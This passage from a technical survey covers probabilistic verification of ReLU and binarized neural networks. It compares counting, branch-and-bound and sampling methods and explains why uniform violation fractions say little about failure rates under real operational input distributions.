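The method suits networks of ReLUs, neurons that output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the formula fixes which ReLUs are active, the network is linear on the region of inputs that produce this pattern. A specification consists of a condition on the input, a condition on the output, an input distribution and a required probability. The distribution is uniform only if the user has no better one. Exact solvers mostly accept piecewise polynomial densities, while Monte Carlo integration also allows others, such as Gaussians.

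An experiment by Morettin and colleagues shows why the distribution belongs in the specification. They generated income data in which women had lower hourly wages and fitted a density estimation tree to 10,000 records. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of eight ReLUs to predict high incomes from working hours, experience and hourly wage. As the network's accuracy approached 90 percent, its rate of positive predictions for women fell sharply relative to the rate for men.

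This finding comes entirely from the distribution, because gender is not an input to the network. If gender were independent of the three inputs, as it is under a uniform distribution, the two rates would be equal.

For another property, Morettin and colleagues deliberately chose the uniform distribution, because a higher wage or longer hours should never lower the predicted income, whatever the population looks like. A network trained on the unbiased data broke this rule for one of these inputs in about 20 percent of the input volume. That is enough to prove a defect, but not to determine how many real people it affects.

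Their largest network had three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. They checked whether its prediction changes with a probability of less than 10 percent near each of 100 test points. In the largest neighbourhoods, 72 points had no counterexample, 16 had some but stayed below 10 percent, and 12 exceeded the limit. An ordinary verifier would have rejected all 28 points with a counterexample.

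The basic solver took an average of 100 seconds for the first group, 27 minutes for the second and 84 minutes for the third. Stopping as soon as the limit was exceeded and searching the most promising parts first reduced the third group's time to 46 minutes. The density was constant within each region of the fitted tree, so it probably had little influence in such small neighbourhoods.

Morettin and colleagues identify two obstacles to handling larger networks. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and integrating over each region gets harder with more inputs. They used only three inputs to limit the difficulty of integration.

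### Measuring the unsafe volume

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* extends the violation fraction to networks with real-valued inputs. It defines the *violation rate* as the fraction of points on a fine grid in a chosen region that violate the property, or the fraction of the region's volume that does if the inputs are continuous. The input distribution is therefore uniform again.

The exact algorithm runs an ordinary verifier twice on a box of inputs, once to look for a violation and once for a safe input. If both exist, it cuts the box in half and repeats this on each half. The violation rate is the total size of the boxes in which every input violates the property. On a small example with a grid of 10,201 points, the algorithm found 8,951 violations, or 87.7 percent. It took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, and with five inputs it did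 not finish within 24 hours.

The paper's approximate algorithm, CountingProVe, repeatedly cuts the input box in two and keeps one side at random. After $s$ cuts, any given violating input is still in the remaining box with probability $1/2^s$. The algorithm counts the violations in that box exactly, multiplies the result by $2^s$ and divides it by $2^\beta$. The expected value of this estimate is $2^{-\beta}$ times the true rate.

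By Markov's inequality, a single run overestimates the rate with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. The minimum of $t$ runs is therefore a valid lower bound with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\beta t}$. The experiments use $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, which makes this probability at least 99.2 percent.

Applying the same procedure to the safe inputs gives an upper bound. The paper reports 99.2 percent confidence for the resulting interval, but each bound can fail separately, so the union bound guarantees only 98.4 percent.

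CountingProVe handled networks with up to ten inputs, as well as ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. For one network and one safety property, it placed the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 percent after four hours. Plain sampling would have done better, since 10,000 uniform draws give a 99 percent confidence interval only about one percentage point wide for a rate of this size. CountingProVe would have an advantage only for much rarer violations.

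Neither algorithm requires a uniform input distribution. The exact one could add up the probabilities of the unsafe boxes instead of their volumes. The proof for CountingProVe also holds if each violating input has its own weight, because each input's chance of staying in the remaining box is still $1/2^s$.

### Branch and bound with probabilities

Branch and bound can stop before it has classified every box. Suppose $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1, and inputs violate the property when $x + y$ exceeds 1.5. We first cut the input square into four equal squares. Bound propagation, which calculates limits on the output from limits on the inputs, proves three of them safe. If we cut the fourth into four again, one piece violates the property throughout, one is safe and two remain undecided.

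The violating piece gives a lower bound on the probability of a violation, and adding the undecided pieces gives an upper bound. The table compares the uniform distribution with one that favours large inputs.

| Distribution | Lower bound | Upper bound | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.25% | 18.75% | 12.5% |
| Density $2x \cdot 2y$ | 19.1% | 46.5% | 34.4% |

Both rows use the same boxes. Like a compiled diagram, a list of classified boxes can be reused with another distribution, but the bounds may be wide if the undecided boxes have high probability under that distribution.

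*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents PV, a fast tool of this type. The paper's problem definition covers any input distribution whose continuous variables have a density. PV's bounds hold with certainty, and under mild conditions it eventually solves any problem it accepts.

In an ACAS Xu robustness study, PV took 21 seconds on average, while the earlier tool SpaceScanner took 33 minutes. PV also took less than a minute on fairness problems that FairSquare couldn't solve in 15 minutes. Boetius and colleagues attribute the gain over FairSquare to replacing computationally intensive logical solving with fast bound propagation.

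Bounds are convenient for fairness because a fairness requirement often compares two probabilities. A common rule requires the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate to be at least 80 percent of the advantaged group's. PV can tighten its bounds until they show whether the ratio is above or below this limit. By contrast, the ratio of two (ε, δ) estimates has a weaker guarantee than either estimate.

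PV can't replace counting on binarized networks. Boetius and colleagues assume that the output changes at a limited rate as the input changes, but a binarized neuron's output jumps between two values. Testing a real-valued version of the network wouldn't help either, since *The #DNN-Verification Problem* warns that binarizing a network generally doesn't preserve its violations.

Splitting on inputs also takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Cutting every input range in half once creates 32 boxes for five inputs and about $10^{30}$ for 100. *BaB-prob* (2025) describes a method that splits on neurons instead. Each branch fixes whether the sums entering certain neurons are positive or negative. Linear bounds on the network then turn the probability of a branch into the probability that several linear functions of the input are all at most 0.

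For Gaussian inputs, these linear functions are also Gaussian, which simplifies the calculation. For other distributions, the method integrates the density or uses Monte Carlo sampling. With sampling, the bounds are estimates, so they are no longer guaranteed to hold.

The table below compares the main methods. For the two diagram methods, the experiments used only uniform weights.

| Method | Distributions allowed | Guarantee | Network size reached |
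|---|---|---|---|
| Binary decision diagrams, Zhang and colleagues | Product distributions and mixtures of them | Exact | Whole input space: 36 inputs, 25 hidden neurons. Within six flips: 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons |
| Sentential decision diagrams, Shi and colleagues | Product distributions and mixtures of them | Exact | 256 inputs, 59 sparsely connected neurons |
| Weighted model integration, Morettin and colleagues | Piecewise polynomial densities, including learned models; others with Monte Carlo integration | Exact for polynomial pieces, statistical with Monte Carlo | 3 inputs, 96 ReLUs |
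| Exact counting, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* | Uniform | Exact on the chosen grid | 2 inputs, 64 ReLUs |
| CountingProVe, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* | Uniform | Interval with about 98 to 99% confidence | 10 inputs, 64 ReLUs; 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs |
| PV, Boetius and colleagues | Any, if the continuous inputs have a density | Certain lower and upper bounds | 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs (ACAS Xu) |

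## What a violation fraction says about deployment risk

Several methods accept an input distribution and return the probability of a violation under it, but nearly all the published counts for binarized networks weight every input equally. A developer about to deploy such a network wants to know how often it will fail in use. This is $D(V)$, the probability of the set of violating inputs $V$ under the *operational distribution* $D$, the distribution of inputs the network meets in use. The violation fraction $U(V)$ bounds $D(V)$ only if no single input is too common under $D$, and for image-sized inputs the bound is almost always too weak to use. If the violation fraction is exactly 0, the probability of a violation is 0 under every distribution.

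### A bound from the most likely input

Suppose that no input has a probability above $2^{-h}$ under $D$. Each of the $|V|$ violating inputs then contributes at most $2^{-h}$ to the probability of a violation, so

$$D(V) \le |V| \cdot 2^{-h} = 2^{n-h}\, U(V).$$

The largest $h$ for which this works is the *min-entropy* of $D$, which *Unconditionally secure ciphers with a short key* (2023) defines as minus the base-2 logarithm of the largest probability. It is $n$ for the uniform distribution and 0 if one input is certain. The bound doubles for each bit that the min-entropy is below $n$.

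In the majority example, $V$ contains 011 and 100, and $U(V)$ is 1/4. If no input has a probability above 1/4, then $h = 2$ and $D(V)$ is at most 1/2. A dataset divided equally among 000, 111, 011 and 100 reaches this limit, so tightening the bound requires knowing more about $D$.

For 100 pixels and $h = 30$, the bound is $2^{70}\,U(V)$. It is below 1 only if $U(V)$ is below $2^{-70}$ (about $8.5 \times 10^{-22}$), or fewer than 1.07 billion violating images out of $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. The bound guarantees at most one failure in a million inputs only if there are no more than 1,073 violating images. The smallest share in NPAQ's trojan results, 0.15 percent, is still about $10^{26}$ images.

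Cryptographers use the same inequality. According to *Condensed Unpredictability* (2015), a secret key whose min-entropy is slightly below its length is, for many applications, basically as good as a uniformly random key. Designers control the random source, so they can keep the shortfall to a few bits, compared with 70 bits in the image example.

Data alone can't supply a useful $h$. If the most likely image has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at most once in $N$ independent draws is about $(1+Np)e^{-Np}$, which is 5 percent at $Np = 4.74$. So if $N$ draws are all different, $p$ is at most $4.74/N$ with 95 percent confidence. With 60,000 different images this gives $h \approx 13.6$, and establishing $h = 30$ would take about five billion images, all different.

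Anyone with that many images could run the network on them directly. If none of them violated the property, the failure rate would be at most about $3/N$ with the same confidence. The min-entropy bound is $4.74\,|V|/N$, which is weaker for every non-empty $V$. A useful $h$ therefore has to come from knowing how the inputs are produced, for example by a random number generator or a well-understood source of noise.

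### Any fraction is compatible with any risk

If there is no limit on the probability $D$ can give to a single input, a violation fraction strictly between 0 and 1 implies nothing about $D(V)$. For example, $D$ could give probability $d$ to one violating input and $1-d$ to one safe input. Then $D(V) = d$, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

Real inputs are varied, but variety constrains the failure rate surprisingly little. Suppose the set $V$ of violating inputs and its complement each contain at least $2^h$ inputs. The deployment distribution $D$ can then spread any probability $d$ evenly over $2^h$ violating inputs and $1-d$ over $2^h$ safe ones. No input has probability above $2^{-h}$, so $D$ has a min-entropy of at least $h$ bits whatever the failure rate $d$. A violation fraction of 1 percent on 100-bit inputs corresponds to about $2^{93.4}$ violating inputs, so even a min-entropy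 of 93 bits would allow any failure rate from 0 to 1.

If $V$ is empty, the sum that defines $D(V)$ has no terms, so the probability of a violation is 0 whatever $D$ is. Likewise, a property that fails on every input fails with probability 1. A SAT solver can prove that $V$ is empty without counting and without a tolerance. The 126 unsatisfiable NPAQ formulas are examples of an empty $V$.

A proof that a network has no violations covers only the inputs that the formula encodes. If there are no violations within two flips of a test image, there may still be some at three. The proof also doesn't apply if the formula excludes the unused codes for race and a software fault later sends the network a record with one of those codes.

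### When the fitted distribution is wrong

A weighted count replaces $U$ with a fitted distribution $\hat D$, and the new difficulty is that $\hat D$ is never quite $D$. The *total variation distance* $t$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. Since $V$ is one such set, the two violation probabilities differ by at most $t$. If $c$ is an (ε, δ) estimate of $\hat D(V)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

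$$\frac{c}{1+\varepsilon} - t \;\le\; D(V) \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,c + t.$$

The counter's error is relative, so it shrinks with the probability, but $t$ does not. In the three-bit example where independent weights gave 25 percent instead of 6.25, $t$ is 31 percent and the actual error is 19 percentage points. Supporting a claim of one in a million requires $t$ to be well below that. Cryptographers meet this requirement by design. *Condensed Unpredictability* gives the rule that a key within $\epsilon$ of uniform adds at most $\epsilon$ to an attacker's chance of success, with $2^{-80}$ as a typical value of $\epsilon$.

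A sample must be huge to establish such a small $t$. Suppose that $D$ agrees with $\hat D$ except that one draw in a million comes from a style of handwriting that $\hat D$ never produces. That style is absent from a sample of 100,000 draws about 90 percent of the time, and the data then look as if $\hat D$ were right. Ruling out a gap of size $t$ at 95 percent confidence takes about $3/t$ draws, and the same draws would bound the network's failure rate directly.

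A limit on the ratio of probabilities is more useful for rare events. If every input is at most $a$ times as likely under $D$ as under $\hat D$, then $D(V) \le a\,\hat D(V)$, however small these probabilities are. The min-entropy bound is the special case where $\hat D$ is uniform and $a = 2^{n-h}$.

A bound on deployment risk can depend heavily on how we measure the difference between the assumed and true input distributions. Suppose a noise model flips each of 100 pixels independently with probability 1 percent, but the true rate is 1.2 percent. The total variation distance is about 7 percent, so a bound based on it allows the true violation probability to be about 7 percentage points above the predicted one, which is too loose for rare failures. But an image with at most five flips is at most 2.1 times as likely as the noise model predicts, so the probability of a violation with at most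 five flips is at most 2.1 times the predicted one.

### Testing on operational data

Instead of modelling $D$, one can collect inputs from it and run the network on them. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no violations in $N$ independent draws is $(1-p)^N$. This falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/N$, so if $N$ inputs produce no violations, the failure rate is below about $3/N$ with 95 percent confidence. Ten thousand inputs without a violation give an upper bound of about 0.03 percent, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million such inputs.

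This bound needs no encoding or fitted distribution, and it doesn't depend on the network's size. It requires that the draws come from the conditions of use and that the developer hasn't used them to train or select the network. It also requires a way to recognise violations. Running the network twice on each record is enough for a fairness query, but finding misread digits means paying people to label the digits.

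When violations are common, sampling is better than counting in nearly every respect. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, 2023) look for small sets of features such that, when an input's values for those features are held fixed, the classifier's prediction stays the same on at least a chosen share of the matching inputs, counted uniformly. They give one algorithm that uses approximate counting and one that uses sampling. With a threshold such as 95 percent, a few thousand samples are enough to tell whether a set of features qualifies, unless its share is close to the threshold.

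The difficulty with rare violations is the number of draws. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, accept sampling as the basic method but expect it to need a prohibitive number of runs for unlikely events. They suggest that a logical analysis of the network could make each draw more informative. Their earlier proposal, which Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) presented in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, works this way. It calls a network probabilistically robust if

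$$\Pr_{x,x' \sim D}\big[\,\|f(x')-f(x)\| \le k\,\|x'-x\| \;\big|\; \|x'-x\| \le r\,\big] \ge 1-\eta.$$

If two inputs from $D$ lie within distance $r$ of each other, their outputs should differ by at most $k$ times the distance between the inputs, except with probability $\eta$. The algorithm first computes a region that contains every possible violation and probably some safe inputs. It then samples inside that region and weights the results by $D$.

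If the analysis proves that all violations lie in a region with a probability of one in a million, and three thousand draws from that region contain no violations, the failure rate is bounded at 0.1 percent within the region and one in a billion overall. Direct sampling would take three billion draws for the same overall bound. But this calculation requires knowing the region's probability, so it again relies on a model of $D$. Mangal and colleagues were still implementing the algorithm and reported no experiments.

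### Rare failures under a trusted model

Counting is most useful when violations are very rare and there are good reasons to trust the distribution. A user who has a model of $D$ can draw from it without collecting data, so only computing time limits sampling. At a million runs per second, a program can test 86 billion inputs in 24 hours, NPAQ's time limit. If none of them fail, the violation rate under the model is at most about $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$. Counting has an advantage over sampling mainly when the rate is below that level.

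Such small numbers make sense for random memory faults. Zhang and colleagues found no adversarial inputs within six flips of eight 784-pixel images. If faults flip each bit independently with probability 1 in 100,000, the chance of seven or more flips in an image is about $3.5 \times 10^{-19}$, which is an upper bound on the probability that its label changes. Confirming this bound by simulation would take about 270,000 years at a million runs per second.

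The result is only as reliable as the noise model. Doubling the flip rate multiplies the bound by about 128, which still leaves it tiny. But a fault that damages a whole row of pixels once in a billion images would have a probability about three billion times the bound for independent flips.

Sampling methods designed for rare events fall between plain sampling and counting. Splitting methods break a one-in-a-billion event into, say, nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten given the previous stage. They estimate each stage's probability from a few thousand draws, then multiply the estimates to get the probability of the whole event. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 papers on estimating a network's failure probability under perturbations, or related quantities, and several use splitting.

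These methods handle much larger networks than NPAQ but lack its guarantee. Baluta and colleagues point out that no efficient sampling method can match NPAQ's relative accuracy on all binarized networks unless NP equals RP, which most complexity theorists doubt. A counter avoids this limit only because it calls a SAT solver, whose running time can be exponential.

Researchers have recently turned to rare failures in language models because the models are used so often. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use has about a 10 percent chance of occurring at least once in 100,000 uses and a 95 percent chance in three million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent in deployment.

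For a fixed prompt, the distribution is known exactly because the model assigns a probability to each response. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use this by sampling from the original model and periodically shifting sampling to unfinished responses that look more likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a form of splitting. It also proposes a score that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which is sensible when a missed risk is worse than a false alarm.

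The distribution of prompts is as uncertain as that of any other operational input. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this uncertainty by extrapolating from the most failure-prone 1 percent and 0.1 percent of prompts in a set of 1,000 to predict the worst case among 100,000. The paper reports accurate forecasts for several kinds of behaviour but acknowledges that the forecasts can be sensitive to the evaluation set, a problem that counting does not solve either.

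### Operational profiles

Software engineers have long described expected use with an *operational profile*, which gives the probability of each kind of input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to neural networks in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*. They divide the input space into cells so small that each should have a single correct label. For every cell $i$ they estimate the probability $Op_i$ of an input landing there, by smoothing the available data into a density, and the share $\lambda_i$ of the cell that the network misclassifies. The failure rate per input is then

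$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\, \lambda_i.$$

This sum over cells has the same form as the sum over Hamming shells. It still assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, but that is easier to defend than assuming uniformity over the whole input space.

| Dataset | Test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Average weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square (main example) | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
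| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

It is hard to predict whether weighting will raise or lower the failure rate without doing the calculation. Weighting raises the rate by 64 percent in the main example, because the boundary between the classes runs through the region with the most data, but lowers it by two thirds for MNIST. For the image datasets, Zhao and colleagues examined only the most probable cells of a compressed representation, so even the unweighted MNIST figure leaves out nearly all of the static that dominates a uniform count.

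The test error is higher than the weighted rate for all three point datasets, and almost ten times as high for the sparse one. If the data are a random sample from the profile, as the paper assumes, both figures estimate the same quantity and should be close. The treatment of cells without data probably contributes to the gap. The method takes the network's own majority answer as the correct label in those cells, so a cell that the network gets entirely wrong is counted as having no errors.

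The stated confidence is also too high. The upper limit for the main example is 0.4899 percent, just above the estimate of 0.4891 percent. With the printed variance, the paper's formula would give an upper limit of 0.88 percent, so either the variance column holds standard deviations or the limits are wrong. Both limits are below the test error of 1.8 percent.

Still, the profile is immediately useful for deciding which failures to look for. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testers who ignore it are likely to waste effort on failures that users will rarely or never meet. A uniform count over all images is an extreme case of this problem.

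### The case for uniform counts

The strongest practical reason to count uniformly is that it requires no data. A new system may have no record of use, and the uniform distribution is a common default, which Morettin and colleagues also adopt. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) tabulates a definition of probabilistic robustness in which perturbations are also drawn uniformly. Mangal and colleagues argue that a proof for some standard distribution still gives useful information when the true distribution is unknown.

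But the result depends on the encoding, as with the codes for race, and someone without data still has to choose one. Baluta and colleagues sorted numerical attributes such as age into groups. Suppose a network fails only for people over 65. The violation fraction is 50 percent if they form one of two age groups and 12.5 percent if they form one of eight, although the people and the network's behaviour are the same. Without data, only claims that hold for every distribution are justified, above all a proof that $V$ is empty.

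Uniform counts also seem to offer a neutral way to compare two networks. For networks A and B with violation sets $V_A$ and $V_B$, however, the difference in risk is

$$D(V_A) - D(V_B) = D(V_A \setminus V_B) - D(V_B \setminus V_A),$$

where $V_A \setminus V_B$ contains the inputs on which only A fails. A smaller count for A doesn't fix the sign of this difference, just as the trojan counts often failed to pick out the snapshot with the highest test success.

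Baluta and colleagues' framework also allows a better comparison, because a formula can contain several networks. A user can search for inputs on which network A fails and network B doesn't. If none exist, A is at least as safe as B under every input distribution. Otherwise, the solver returns examples, and the user can judge whether such inputs will ever occur.

A third argument for counting is that a test set can miss the images on which an attacker will put a trojan trigger, while a count includes every image with the trigger. This is an advantage if the attacker may put the trigger on any image. But if the trigger will appear on handwritten digits, stamping it on real digits and running the network measures the danger more directly.

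A count over the whole input space also will not reveal a trigger that nobody suspects, because finding one is a search problem. Images with a given four-pixel pattern make up one sixteenth of the space, so a perfect trojan could raise the target label's share by at most 6.25 percentage points. For a 20-pixel pattern, the limit is about one in a million, far below the tolerance of any count NPAQ has produced.

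Some users may distrust fitted models because a developer could try several until one gives a low failure rate. Publishing results for several plausible models, which a regulator or customer could choose in advance, addresses this worry better than a uniform count does. Anyone can reproduce a uniform count, but the uniform distribution is also a model, and for digits it is about as far from the data as a model can be. If 99 percent of the digits in use lie within 20 flips of a training image, their total variation distance from the uniform distribution is almost 0.99, because uniform draws land there at most about 3 times in 100,000. A fitted model with a distance of 0.1 would be useless for one-in-a-million claims but much closer to the real distribution.

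### Attackers who choose the input

All of these probabilities assume that inputs arrive without regard to whether they cause a failure, but an attacker looks for inputs that do. If the attacker can submit any input in a region and find a violating one, the attack succeeds no matter how many other violations the region contains. Zhao therefore links the existence of adversarial inputs to security, and their probability to reliability and safety.

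An attacker who guesses inputs uniformly at random needs about $2^{70}$ attempts on average to find a violation if the violation fraction is $2^{-70}$. Attackers usually know more than that. They can follow the network's gradients, study a copy of it or use the same solvers as the defender, and none of these methods depends on violations being common.

A low fraction also gives little protection against attackers who modify existing inputs. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, proved that if a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of uniformly distributed bit strings of length $n$, at least half of all strings lie within $1.52\sqrt{n}$ flips of an error. For 100 bits that is about 15 flips. The proof applies to any set that makes up 1 percent of the space, because Hamming balls have the fewest close neighbours for their size.

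Diochnos and colleagues note that their result doesn't cover distributions that generate images. Real digits could all lie in the half of the space further from any error, or they could be much closer to one than 15 flips. For security, the relevant calculation is a proof that no change an attacker can make causes a violation, and an ordinary verifier provides that without counting.

### Changing conditions and unequal harm

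Even an accurate $D$ describes a particular period and place. A postal service may start to receive mail from another country, or a bank may advertise to younger customers. If the new distribution is within total variation distance $s$ of the old one, the failure rate can rise by up to $s$, and for any non-empty $V$ some distribution within that distance causes the full increase (up to a rate of 1). Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the profile from live data and adding a detector for sudden changes. The violation set stays the same until someone retrains the network or changes the property, so a compiled diagram needs only another pass with weights from the new distribution.

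A user may know which groups of inputs a network will receive but not the share of each. Let $D_1, \dots, D_m$ be the distributions for $m$ groups, such as styles of handwriting from different countries. For any mix of these groups, the overall failure rate lies between the lowest and the highest of the group failure rates $D_j(V)$. The highest is therefore a safe upper bound, as long as no new group appears and each $D_j$ is accurate. For noise whose distribution is entirely unknown, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative risk estimator.

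A probability of violation also treats all violations as equally bad. Zhao and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where reading red as green endangers people and the opposite mistake only affects performance. If $V_j$ is the set of inputs that cause failure type $j$, and each such failure costs $c_j$, the expected harm per input is

$$\sum_j c_j\, D(V_j).$$

Suppose a network classifies red as green on 0.001 percent of inputs and green as red on 1 percent, and that the first mistake is 10,000 times as harmful. The first mistake then accounts for ten times as much expected harm as the second. Halving the rate of the second mistake would cut the total number of errors almost in half but reduce the expected harm by less than 5 percent.

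A counter can handle each type of failure with its own formula, and the weighted sum is still accurate to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, as it is for weight bands and shells. But errors in the input distribution become more serious, because a total variation distance of $t$ can shift the expected harm by $t$ times the harm of the worst failure, which here is 10,000 times as much as it could shift the count of harmless mistakes.

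How much of this harm occurs also depends on the system around the network. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of whole systems, which may include backup sensors, automatic shutdown and human supervision. For a system that acts on request, such as an emergency shutdown, engineers use the *probability of failure per demand*. A misreading that a second sensor always corrects does not add to this probability. But if both sensors fail in the same fog, the backup gives no protection on those inputs, and multiplying the two failure rates would greatly understate the risk.
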